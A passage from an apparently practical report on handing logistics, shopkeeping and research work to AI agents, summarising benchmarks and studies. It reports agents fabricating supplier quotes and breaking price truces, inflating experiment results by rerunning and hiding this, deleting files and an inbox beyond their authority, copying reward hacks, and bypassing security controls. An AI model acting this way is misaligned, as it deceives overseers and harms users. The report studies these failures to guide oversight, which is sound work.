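| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103,040 |
| Kimi K3 | 91,520 |

Every agent made money, and GPT-6.1 Sol finished with 47% more than the program. The other four did worse than the program in every run. Kimi K3 ordered the same bundle of 21 products six times, including some that weren't selling, and bought 80 more units of one product when the warehouse already had 2,158. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash paid for a visit to add four units to a machine that had earned 5 yuan since the previous day's visit. GLM-5.3-Flash tried to distribute more units than it had, corrected the mistake, and repeated it five days later.

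Shi and colleagues ran each model only three times, and they assumed the profit margins and operating costs. Still, a company should compare its agent with an ordinary program before letting the agent order stock. If the program does better, it can set the order quantities while the agent reads suppliers' emails and handles late deliveries.

### Agents that run a shop

Running a shop also means negotiating with suppliers and dealing with customers. *Vending-Bench* (2025) tests this by having an agent run a simulated vending machine. In the current version, described in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the agent runs the business for a simulated year and has to cope with dishonest suppliers and delayed deliveries. In another version, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents compete.

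In a July 2026 Arena test, Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). But TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that the model made up competitors' quotes when bargaining with suppliers and broke 11 price truces with rivals. It also paid customers only $8.54 in refunds over six runs, compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's $655. A company choosing by balance alone would have picked Opus 5 and might later have faced angry customers.

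Conduct doesn't improve steadily from one model to the next. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that Opus 4.8 showed none of its predecessors' deceptive behaviour, but earned much less and fell for scam suppliers. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that the next model, Claude Fable 5, moved back towards the earlier deceptive behaviour. Companies should therefore test each new model for both profit and conduct.

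Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) tried the same idea with a real shop in the company's San Francisco office. In the first phase, Claude Sonnet 3.7 sold metal cubes at a loss, and customers talked it into many discounts. It also did not accept an offer of $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online. When an employee questioned giving a staff discount when nearly all the customers were staff, the agent announced that it would stop offering discount codes, but Anthropic reports that it was offering them again within days.

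The second phase used newer models, and loss-making weeks largely disappeared. The agent could now always see what it had paid for each item, and it had to research prices and delivery times before making an offer. Adding a second agent as chief executive helped less. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled, and the chief executive approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused. Anthropic points out that both agents used the same model and shared many of its weaknesses.

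Both agents were also ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January, until an employee told them that American law has banned such contracts since 1958. The shopkeeping agent still couldn't buy anything without checking with a person.

Andon Labs, which helped run Project Vend, has since put an agent called Luna in charge of a shop in San Francisco. Luna forgot the lateness policy it had written, but later dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026). *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that people reviewed the decision and carried it out. The shop was losing money in September 2026, according to Schäfer in *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco*.

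These agents abandoned or forgot policies they had set, so a company shouldn't rely on an agent's memory to enforce a policy. A company that never wants to sell below cost can program the till to block such sales.

### Why policies need more care than transactions

Suppose a distributor sells 100 cases of juice a week and waits four weeks for each delivery. Its policy is to keep a total of 500 cases in the warehouse or on order, so it orders 100 a week and has 100 in the warehouse after each week's sales. An agent then takes over the ordering and counts only the cases in the warehouse.

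| Week | Cases the agent orders | Cases in the warehouse after sales |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 400 each week | 100 |
| 5 | 100 | 400 |
| 6 | 0 | 700 |
| 7 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 8 | 0 | 1,300 |

Each order looks sensible, and a person approving the orders one at a time might well agree. The warehouse has 100 cases and the target is 500, so the agent orders 400. By the time the first large delivery arrives in week 5, the agent has ordered 1,600 cases instead of 400. Stock rises to 13 times its usual level, and the supplier then receives no orders for 12 weeks.

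A reviewer would be more likely to catch this error by reading the rule itself, or by watching the total stock in the warehouse and on order. An order limit of 150 cases a week would also have reduced the excess orders in the first four weeks from 1,200 cases to 200, but someone would have to raise the limit when demand really increased.

The company can also test a policy in a simulation based on last year's sales. Identical runs can differ so much that one good run proves little. As with graded answers, it takes 59 runs without a serious failure to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of runs would fail. These runs can be cheap, since Amar's whole pilot cost less than $1 in model fees. An even better option is for the agent to propose a rule, a person to approve it, and ordinary software to apply it the same way every time.

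Similarly, a mistake in pricing strategy, such as the missing fuel surcharge described earlier, affects every quote, while a single low quote affects only one load.

C.H. Robinson has also handed part of this work to an agent. According to Lee, employees used to leave a pricing strategy unchanged for 30 or even 90 days. Now the company can set a strategy at 8 a.m., and the agent starts testing it by 8:05 and may adjust it hundreds of times a day. With such fast feedback, the company can stop a bad strategy early. But 600,000 requests a year averages only about six every five minutes, so the agent would need other data to tell a bad strategy from bad luck. A company that copies this approach should set a minimum margin and limit how far the agent can move prices in a day.

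### An order for handing over logistics work

Before automating anything, C.H. Robinson mapped its processes and eliminated tasks that added no value. A company that has done the same could hand over the remaining work in this order:

1. Tracking and missed pickups. The agent can phone carriers and record their answers without review, because mistakes usually come to light within a day or so and cost little.
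2. Order entry and appointments. Employees can correct most mistakes before the truck leaves. They should compare a sample of orders with the customers' emails, because a wrong weight or address may not come to light until the truck arrives.
3. Quotes. The agent can answer known customers within a price range that a person has set. A low quote may bind the broker, but the loss is limited to one load, and an audit of accepted quotes will reveal it within days.
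4. Bookings and routine reorders. These come after quotes because they commit the company's money and may be expensive to cancel. The agent can book carriers up to a maximum price and send reorders that ordinary software has calculated, within the kind of spending limits described earlier for purchase orders.
5. Costly exceptions, such as rerouting a shipment of medicine after a port closes. The agent gathers the facts and proposes a solution, but a person decides, because such cases are too rare and varied for a pilot to measure the agent's error rate.
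6. Standing policies. The agent can propose pricing strategies and reorder rules, which the company tests in simulations and a person approves. The agent may later adjust them within narrow limits, starting with prices, because a broker learns within days that a price was wrong, while a warehouse may take weeks to fill.

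## How well agents do research

Agents can now do many specialist calculations as accurately as leading experts, but they are much worse at choosing what to investigate and judging what a result means. These decisions affect all the work that follows, as a standing policy does in logistics. A badly chosen question is harder to correct than a bad policy, because no customer or supplier will complain about it.

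### Problems with a definite answer

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics. Specialists supplied the problems, often by changing a calculation from one of their recent papers. In one problem, the agent had to simulate a fluid flowing over a flat plate and work out the width of the main disturbances just above the surface. A leading expert would typically need up to a day for one of these problems, and a physicist from a neighbouring specialty much longer. Each answer was a number or series of numbers that an agent couldn't guess.

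| Agent | Right answers with web access | Right answers without it | Cost per problem with web access |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 | $2.33 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 | $4.81 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 | $1.90 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 27 | 25 | $0.75 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 | $6.23 at list prices |

Each agent attempted the set only once under each condition, so small differences may be due to chance. GLM 5.3 did worse with web access mainly because of a sign error early in a series of linked problems. An agent that answers 49 of 50 problems correctly could still have an error rate of up to about 9% on similar problems, at 95% confidence.

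GPT-6 Astra initially seemed to have made several more errors, but when the researchers consulted the experts, they found subtle mistakes in the experts' own solutions. The agent's answer was right in all of these cases. A company that compares an agent's answers with its employees' should therefore recheck both whenever they differ, or a good agent could fail its pilot because of other people's mistakes. Matching answers can also be wrong. Some of the experts had used AI tools to solve their problems, so an expert and an agent could have made the same mistake.

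The one problem that no agent solved was to find an equation that would produce a given curve. Chandra and colleagues included it because researchers face a similar task when they have to explain slightly imprecise data.

*PHYRD* (2026), another physics benchmark, points out that a right number also doesn't prove that the reasoning behind it is right. An engineer who needs the pressure in one pipe can use the number, but someone has to check the derivation before the engineer reuses the agent's formula for other pipes.

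### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, people can accept an agent's result without reading its argument, because a program called a proof checker can confirm that each step follows from the previous ones by fixed logical rules. To use Lean, the best-known proof checker, a person or an agent writes both the theorem and the proof in Lean's formal language.

A formal proof that the sum of two even numbers is even starts by defining an even number as twice some whole number. If a = 2k and b = 2m, then a + b = 2k + 2m = 2(k + m), which is again twice a whole number. Lean checks each step and rejects the proof if one doesn't follow, whether a professor or an AI agent wrote it. A small core program, called the kernel, does the final check, so a fault in the larger tools that help people and agents find proofs may waste time, but it can't make the kernel accept a false step.

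A person still has to confirm that the formal theorem states the intended claim and that the proof doesn't rely on extra assumptions. If someone defined an even number as any multiple of one, Lean would accept a proof that every whole number is even.

Chandra and colleagues list the "dying percolation conjecture" among the open problems that AI agents have recently solved. It concerns an infinite grid in which each link between neighbouring points is open with the same probability. Below a critical probability, the open links form only finite clusters, and above it they also form an infinite one. The theorem is that there is no infinite cluster at exactly the critical probability, in a grid of any dimension from two upwards. The proof has a Lean version, so a mathematician who wants to use the theorem can check the definitions of the grid, the open links and the critical probability, which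 is far less work than following the proof.

Definitions take more effort to check in physics. Linford (2026), in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work*, reports that physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed the Lean version of an AI-made proof about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics. The 1,147-page written proof was still unreleased. Lean can check that the theorem follows from its definitions without anyone reading those pages, but it can't check whether the definitions describe the physical theory. An organisation that relies on a proof like this should have its own expert check the definitions.

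Few questions outside mathematics and software are precise enough for a proof checker to verify the answers. It can't confirm, for example, that a drug works or that a market will grow.

### Improving a score and inventing a method

Agents also do well when they can measure their own progress. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had models compete to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The starting method needed 3,290 steps and the human record was 2,600. Prime Intellect reports that Claude Fable 5 got down to 3,010 steps in a day and 2,726 in just under nine days, which closed 82% of the gap between the starting method and the human record. None of the models found a fundamentally new method.

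The same model did far worse when it had to invent a training technique. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each received 3,000 hours of computing time on AI chips, without internet access, and had to develop a new technique that beat a strong existing one. Epoch compared their results with those of a recent technique designed by people, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper that introduced that technique.

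GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, apparently by copying older methods. The figure rises to 35% if we ignore how much its method slowed training. Fable 5 achieved 2%, according to Owen's full report of the same name (2026).

Both models also overstated their results. They repeated almost identical training runs until one happened to score well, and their working notes show that they knew this would inflate the score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model. Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's write-up didn't mention its own at all.

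Reruns can make a useless method look good. If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average, even if the method does nothing. A company should decide beforehand how many runs count, then repeat the winning run, because a lucky score will usually fall back towards the average.

Two newer models had probably been trained on the paper, but this helped less than one might expect. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score in the study by partly rebuilding the human technique, but left this out of its write-up. Claude Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it but stopped after several failed experiments. Agents therefore seem to have trouble both thinking of new ideas and carrying them out.

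### Whole research projects

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had agents write entire papers. They took the research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent using Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of credit for AI models, computing time for experiments and full web access. The researchers behind the original papers then graded the agent's version as if it were a conference submission. They gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

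The two agents did all the engineering without help, and their early ideas were much like those of the original researchers. But they tested these ideas on small datasets, some of them artificial, and presented the lack of an effect as an important finding. If an experiment has only a 30% chance of detecting a real effect, failing to find one is weak evidence that it doesn't exist. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

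The agents also had AI reviewers read their drafts dozens of times. The reviewers identified many of the problems that the human graders later raised, and they never recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. A company could have a researcher step in after the second rejection instead of after six days.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew an AI had written what they were reading. They may also have preferred their own approach. However, Kirgis and colleagues saw nearly all the same failures when they repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol, though stronger models have come out since.

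Anonymous peer review wouldn't necessarily have been a better test. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, they reached different decisions on roughly a quarter of them. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and publicise only the ones that get in. A company shouldn't take one accepted paper as evidence that an agent is reliable.

### Everyday research work

Most researchers spend their days on smaller jobs than writing a conference paper. Epoch AI has tested models on its own employees' work, including short research reports, charts, data tools and experiment designs. In the October 2026 round, six models attempted 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had a workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get, and made one attempt at each task without human help.

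*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the requirements Epoch sets for its staff. Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the tested models' output length limit too low, so 22% of runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

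A second round in November included two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble identifying the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so a company shouldn't rely on a model to grade its own work.

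An agent that scores 82% may save less than 82% of the work, because the requirements it missed may be the hardest ones and someone has to find out which they are. In the October round, models produced promising research directions but had trouble turning them into practical experiments.

Some smaller research steps are ready to hand over. Epoch removed basic chart-making from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step. But the same model made a cluttered graphic when it had to work out Epoch's style from examples and decide what to leave out.

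### Anthropic's estimate of AI-led research

Anthropic's account of its own research seems far more optimistic. In September 2026, the company estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people supervised the work Claude led.

The 26% figure is compatible with Epoch's results, because a supervisor can reject a poor result and tell Claude to try again, while Epoch's models had one attempt and no help. Research and development also includes a lot of engineering, which the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study handled alone. So the 26% is not the share of research that Anthropic could leave unsupervised.

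The true share may be lower than the models' ratings indicate if the models favour their own work, as Epoch's results suggest, or higher if they overstate human involvement, as Claude sometimes did when it classified tool calls. A company measuring the same thing should also have people rate a random sample of projects.

If people spent no time on 26% of the work and everything else stayed the same, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. Claude also helps with the rest, but Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that research was significantly faster with AI, though probably not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

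Anthropic has also tested how well Claude chooses the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the researcher's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. A laboratory could run a similar test on 100 of its own past decisions. A researcher who hadn't worked on those projects would compare each of the agent's choices with the original one, without knowing which was which.

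Good supervision still requires expertise. In its study of coding sessions, Anthropic found that Claude did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the subject. But Chandra and colleagues note that agents can now solve some of the problems that once gave new physicists their first original result. Laboratories may have to keep assigning these problems as exercises, or they could run short of people who can supervise the agents.

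### Checking a literature or market report

Many companies that will never ask an agent for a new theory may well ask it to summarize what others have found. Suppose an agent writes a report on Europe's market for refrigerated trucks that makes 40 claims, each citing a source. If each claim has a 3% chance of lacking support in its source, and these errors are independent, about 70% of such reports will contain at least one unsupported claim.

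Invented sources are the easiest problem to find, because software can look up every reference, but real sources that an agent has misused are harder to spot. In Chandra and colleagues' test, two agents found the right paper but copied its formulas for five dimensions into a four-dimensional problem. Similarly, a market report on refrigerated trucks could cite a real sales figure that covers all trucks.

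Agents can also leave out important sources. Epoch's models barely mentioned earlier methods even when their own notes showed they had built on them, and the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study engaged only superficially with the literature. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes a similar weakness in a test of 91 tasks. Claude Fable 5 scored highest but fully solved only 3% of them. Stronger models met the obvious requirements but missed details that a reader would notice only by combining several sources.

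A reviewer of the truck report would therefore have four things to check. The times are assumptions for a report that gives page numbers.

| What the reviewer checks | Time |
|---|---|
| Whether all 25 sources exist | 5 minutes, with software |
| Whether the source supports each of the 40 claims | 120 minutes, at 3 minutes each |
| Whether the evidence for the ten most important claims has the right date, country and definitions, and whether apparently separate sources all copied one original | 60 minutes, at 6 minutes each |
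| Whether the report omits important sources | 45 minutes, for a separate search |

The total is 230 minutes, just under four hours. If an analyst would need two eight-hour days to write the report, the agent can speed up the work by a factor of at most about four.

The reviewer could save an hour by checking the ten most important claims and a random ten of the other 30. If three of those 30 lack support, the sample has a 72% chance of including at least one, and the reviewer would then check the rest. But the company can save more time by requiring the agent to quote the passage behind every claim. Software can confirm that the quote appears in the source, so the reviewer only has to judge whether it supports the claim. If that takes one minute instead of three, checking the whole report takes two and a half hours.

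Quotations don't help with omissions, because nothing in the report shows what is missing. To measure omissions, the company can assign topics that its staff know well and count how many of the most important sources the agent finds. It can measure unsupported claims at the same time, preferably by checking a few claims from each of many reports, because errors within one report may share a cause, such as a source that the agent misread.

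### What to hand over first in research

| Order | Work | What the agent may do without review | What a person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Machine-checked proofs | Find and write the proof | Checks the theorem, definitions and assumptions |
| 2 | Searches, data extraction and basic charts | Do the work and give a page number for each figure | Checks figures before anyone relies on them |
| 3 | Calculations with a definite answer | Calculate, then repeat by a different method | Sets the problem; audits a sample |
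| 4 | Improving a measured result | Run experiments within a fixed computing budget | Repeats the winning run |
| 5 | Literature and market reports | Write drafts | Checks claims and looks for omissions before use |
| 6 | Open-ended experiments | Suggest designs and write the code | Approves the design; interprets the results |
| 7 | Choosing questions and deciding what to publish | Make suggestions | Decides |

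Proofs are the first research task to hand to agents because Lean catches every false step without human review, but few organisations need proofs. Most can more practically start with searches and charts, since a colleague can check them quickly and discard the bad ones.

The best agents may well be more accurate at physics calculations than at searching, but a wrong calculation can be hard to recognise. Repeating the calculation by a different method helps, as does testing it on a simple case with a known answer. If a bridge design depends on the result, an engineer should check that calculation rather than rely on spot checks of the agent's work.

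The computing budget limits the losses from experiments that try to improve a score. Reports come later in the order of tasks to hand to agents, even though companies may want to hand them over sooner, because a misleading claim reads just like a sound one and a thorough check takes hours.

Choosing the research question is the last task to hand to agents, because experts can't quickly judge the choice and a bad choice can waste months. If four researchers who each cost $10,000 a month spend six months on the wrong question, the laboratory loses $240,000. Having one of them review the agent's suggestions for two days beforehand would cost about $1,000.

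## Whether agents stay within their authority

An agent can do a task well and still do something it had no permission to do. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who asks an agent to suggest which work emails to archive or delete. The agent returns a sensible list, but it also archives several threads and deletes a few promotional messages. The user loses nothing important, but had asked only for suggestions.

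A company that grades only the finished list in a pilot would count this as a success, even though the agent might delete a contract next time. Before letting an agent act without review, a company therefore needs evidence that the agent's work is accurate enough and that the agent stays within its scope of authority, the set of actions the person delegating has permitted.

### How often agents overreach

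Zhang and colleagues collected 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their authority and turned them into 286 simulated tasks in ten fields, including finance and office work. For each task, they specified the user's instruction, what counted as completing it, and which actions would be overreach. The simulated systems didn't block those actions, but the agent could always finish the task without them. It could also ask a simulated user questions.

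The researchers ran every task with four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort, on three software packages that connect a model to its tools, for a total of 24 combinations and 6,864 runs. Agents overreached in 19.2% of the runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3, both using the same software and high reasoning effort. Across all the models, higher reasoning effort barely changed the rate.

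In one task, the user wanted an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult an online forum. The agent found the right fix, but it also used the user's account to post a reply that contained sensitive code. In another task, an agent had to find a quarterly target figure in its own workspace. It searched outside the workspace, read a private finance file and ran out of steps before finishing.

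Across the 24 combinations, task completion was uncorrelated with whether agents stayed within their authority. Among the runs that completed the task, 19.1% included overreach.

Every task behind the 19.2% came from a real case of overreach or a variation on one, so the figure is not an estimate for ordinary office work. *SNARE* (2026) found a similar rate of 19.51% for coding agents, but its tasks were also designed to provoke overreach. On the other hand, Zhang and colleagues counted only the actions they had listed beforehand, so they may have missed others.

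A study compared 87 pairs of tasks that matched except for what might lead the agent to overreach. One version contained a malicious instruction planted by an outsider. The other contained an ordinary pressure, such as a permitted method that took more steps than a forbidden shortcut, or an old instruction that still seemed to apply. Agents overreached in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressure and 17.6% with malicious instructions. Developers may have trained models to recognise attacks more than to notice the limits of a request. A company that tests its agent only against attackers will miss much of this overreach.

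Agents that asked the user something before finishing overreached less often, in 14.0% of runs compared with 21.6%. This doesn't prove that asking helped, since the simulated user always gave a clear answer and the cases in which agents asked may have been different. Agents often asked too late. In 214 of the 313 runs in which an agent both overreached and asked a question, it asked only after it had first overreached.

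Clear instructions seem to help more. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested four coding products on harmless requests, such as tidying a folder that held two junk files, some project files and the only copy of the login details for a live system. Three of the four products deleted the login details. In one set of paired scenarios, Claude Code never overreached when the request spelled out what the user consented to, but it overreached in 17.1% of the scenarios without that statement.

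The software around the model also affected how often agents overreached. OpenHands, which was set up to ask before continuing, overreached in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs depending on the model, compared with 5.4% to 27.7% for the other three products. But when Zhang and colleagues tested OpenHands, it did barely better than the alternatives, so its advantage probably depends on how a company configures it.

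### When to act and when to ask

An agent that asks about everything saves no time. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tests whether models can tell when a question is worth asking. Each of its 156 short scenarios gives an instruction, some context and a proposed action. The model can act, ask for permission ("May I permanently delete this file?"), request a missing fact ("Which of the two final reports do you mean?") or refuse.

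The benchmark includes 48 pairs of scenarios designed to differ in a single feature. In one pair, the user asks the agent to clean up generated files. In the first scenario, the agent can move a thumbnail to the trash, where it can be recovered for 30 days. In the second, it can only delete the thumbnail permanently. A sensible agent should be more willing to act in the first. The table shows how ten models responded to each kind of change.

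| What changed within the pair | Change in how often models chose to act, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The user had not asked for the action | Down 78 to 100 |
| A mistake would cost more | Down 0 to 65 |
| Nobody could undo the action | Down 17 to 63 |
| Other people would see the result | Between down 17 and up 2 |

All the models detected when nobody had requested the action, but their responses to stakes and reversibility varied widely. These figures are rough because 13 of the 24 pairs on stakes and reversibility also changed something else.

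Three computer science students labelled the same scenarios. The models agreed with the students' majority choice 51% to 73% of the time, while always choosing to act would have matched it 46% of the time. High agreement could be misleading, because Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agreed with the students most often but acted just as often when the stakes were higher. A crude rule based on risky words beat eight of the ten models, though Pochampally wrote it after seeing the scenarios.

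The students were unanimous on only 79 of the 156 scenarios, split two to one on 70 and had no majority on seven. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.44 across the four responses and 0.54 on the simpler question of whether to act at all. Because disagreements like these are about what a user would want, a better model can't resolve them and the company has to decide.

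Models follow a decision well once somebody has written it down. When Pochampally gave three of the models explicit policies, they were 97% to 100% accurate, and all six mistakes were unnecessary questions. A freight broker that tells its agent to ask before quoting below cost can expect better results than one that tells it to use good judgment.

A company should judge how careful an agent is by its actions, because asking the agent how careful it would be is a poor test. When the models carried out 48 of the scenarios with simulated tools, every one of them stopped to ask less often than it had when judging a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite stopped to ask 4.2% of the time, compared with 47.5% when judging. The two tests differed in several ways, so the cause of the drop is unclear.

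It should also use its own tasks, because a model's ranking can differ between tests. GPT-5.6 Sol overreached least in Zhang and colleagues' test, but in DelegationBench it chose to act in 55% of the cases where the students would have held back, the third-highest share of the ten models.

### What users complain about

*Babysitting AI Agents* shows which of these failures people encounter in practice. Its researchers used a model to search 163,487 Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 and found 6,623 reports of agents handling a task in ways their users didn't expect. They sorted the reports into 23 categories, including these:

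| What the agent did | Share of reports |
|---|---|
| Kept running without making progress | 15.4% |
| Ignored an explicit instruction | 13.0% |
| Departed from the expected or agreed plan | 11.5% |
| Misreported what it had done | 10.3% |
| Acted outside the task | 7.5% |
| Took a consequential action without asking | 4.2% |
| Bypassed a security control | 1.3% |
| Asked when it should have carried on | 1.2% |

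Complaints about agents that ask too much were rare, but the problem may be more common than that suggests. People post about dramatic failures more than minor annoyances, and most of the posts came from communities interested in coding or in running their own models. When the researchers surveyed 73 experienced users, they found no relation between the share who had encountered each failure and how often it appeared on Reddit.

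The survey participants rated bypassing security at 4.2 out of 5 for seriousness and asking too much at 1.9. They also expected the most serious failures to be the hardest to notice, which is a problem for any company that waits for complaints before restricting an agent.

Among participants who had experienced a failure, the most common long-term remedy was to change the agent's instructions. This is quick, and results from Qu and colleagues suggest it often works, but it stops working if the agent loses the instruction.

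### The instruction that disappeared

Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, spent weeks trying the OpenClaw agent on a test inbox. In February 2026 she let it work on her real inbox and told it to ask for confirmation before acting. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the agent deleted the entire inbox. The OECD's incident record, *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), puts the loss at hundreds of emails and adds that she tried repeatedly to stop the agent remotely, and she eventually had to run to the computer.

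Yue said the agent lost her original instruction in her real inbox, which was probably too large. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* explains that when a long session fills the agent's working memory, the software compresses what is there to make room.

This didn't happen in the successful trials, presumably because the test inbox never filled the memory. A company should therefore test an agent on as much material as it will handle in real use. Even then, a login that couldn't delete email, or a stop button that worked without the agent's cooperation, would have protected Yue better than any instruction.

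### How cheating spreads

Agents that work in teams can pick up bad behaviour from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade code written just to pass the test. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed or report the faulty test.

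When agents using GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' code, which an automatic check had marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that could see an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that could see only honest work.

Catching a cheat gave limited protection against later cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record still cheated. They may have learned a method that worked from the record, even though it also showed that the reviewer disapproved. Deleting rejected cheats from the record seems a sensible precaution, though Vaid hasn't tested whether it would help.

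Vaid also planted one cheater in each of several networks of 256 agents, where every agent could see the work of six neighbours. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating reached only 12%. Warnings were much less effective once a cheat appeared in the record as accepted.

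Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid notes that another study found an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking may depend on the setting. All the tasks were programming problems, and most of the experiments began with a planted cheat.

Similar conditions could arise in logistics. Suppose a freight company's system closes a missed-pickup case once an agent enters a collection time. If one agent enters the scheduled time without phoning the carrier, other agents that consult past cases will have an accepted example to copy. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes checks that the agents can't see. Here, the company could compare the collection times with the carriers' own records before it closes a case.

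### Why copies fail together

Copies of one model can make the same mistake without communicating. Suppose a supplier introduces a new invoice format, and each of a company's 50 clerks independently has a 2% chance of misreading it. On average one clerk gets it wrong, and a colleague may well notice. If 50 copies of one agent replace the clerks, each copy's chance of misreading the format may still be 2%, but a format that confuses one copy will probably confuse them all. The average number of mistakes stays at one, but the company now has a 2% chance of 50 mistakes at once, which would cost $100,000 at $2,000 each.

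Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that agents tend to fail on the same cases. They ran 30 of their tasks three times with each combination of model and software. Agents completed the task without overreach in 75.7% of individual runs. If success had been equally likely on every task and independent between runs, all three runs would have succeeded 43% of the time (0.757³ ≈ 0.43). All three actually succeeded 63.6% of the time, because failures were concentrated in particular tasks.

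Using several different models reduces this risk, but perhaps not by much. In DelegationBench, the ten models agreed with one another more (a score of 0.64) than the three students did (0.44). The comparison is rough, because each model's choice combined five answers while each student gave only one.

One correction fixes every copy of the agent, so it is worth catching a shared mistake early. The company could give a new format or rule to one copy first and check the results before the others use it. Its loss cap also has to cover the combined losses of all the copies.

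### What to enforce outside the model

When a company can state a limit exactly, it should have software enforce it. The alternative is to put the rule in the prompt and hope the model complies, which *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls a "Pretty Please" request. *AGENTCAP* (2026) describes a better arrangement, in which the model chooses what to attempt and separate software determines whether the model has the authority to do it.

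*If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) tested a layer of this kind between agents and business software. The layer almost eliminated leaks to the agent and forbidden actions, but agents also completed fewer of their tasks. The researchers work for Redpanda Data, which has a production version of the layer and so has an interest in the result.

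Employees may not realise whether software enforces the rules they write for an agent. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that rules written by ordinary users generally depend on the model's compliance, while software can enforce those written by developers. If an accounts clerk types "never change bank details" into an agent's settings, somebody with control of the payment system still has to remove the agent's permission to change them.

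| | Enforce with software | Leave to the agent's judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Research | No changes to raw data; no access to test answers; no publishing | Which papers to read; how to organise the analysis |
| Logistics | Price range; approved carriers; who can receive messages | Which approved carrier suits the load; how to word a reply |
| Finance | Approved payees; total payments; no changes to bank details | Which records probably match; how to explain a difference |

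Many instructions don't fit clearly in either column. No fixed rule can determine which files a user would miss after asking an agent to "tidy this folder", and an agent with permission to delete junk can also delete login details. The company can reduce the harm by having the software move files to the trash instead of deleting them, and by stating what the agent should leave alone. An automated check can catch some of the remaining mistakes. Where a wrong guess would do serious harm that is hard to undo, the system should make the agent ask first.

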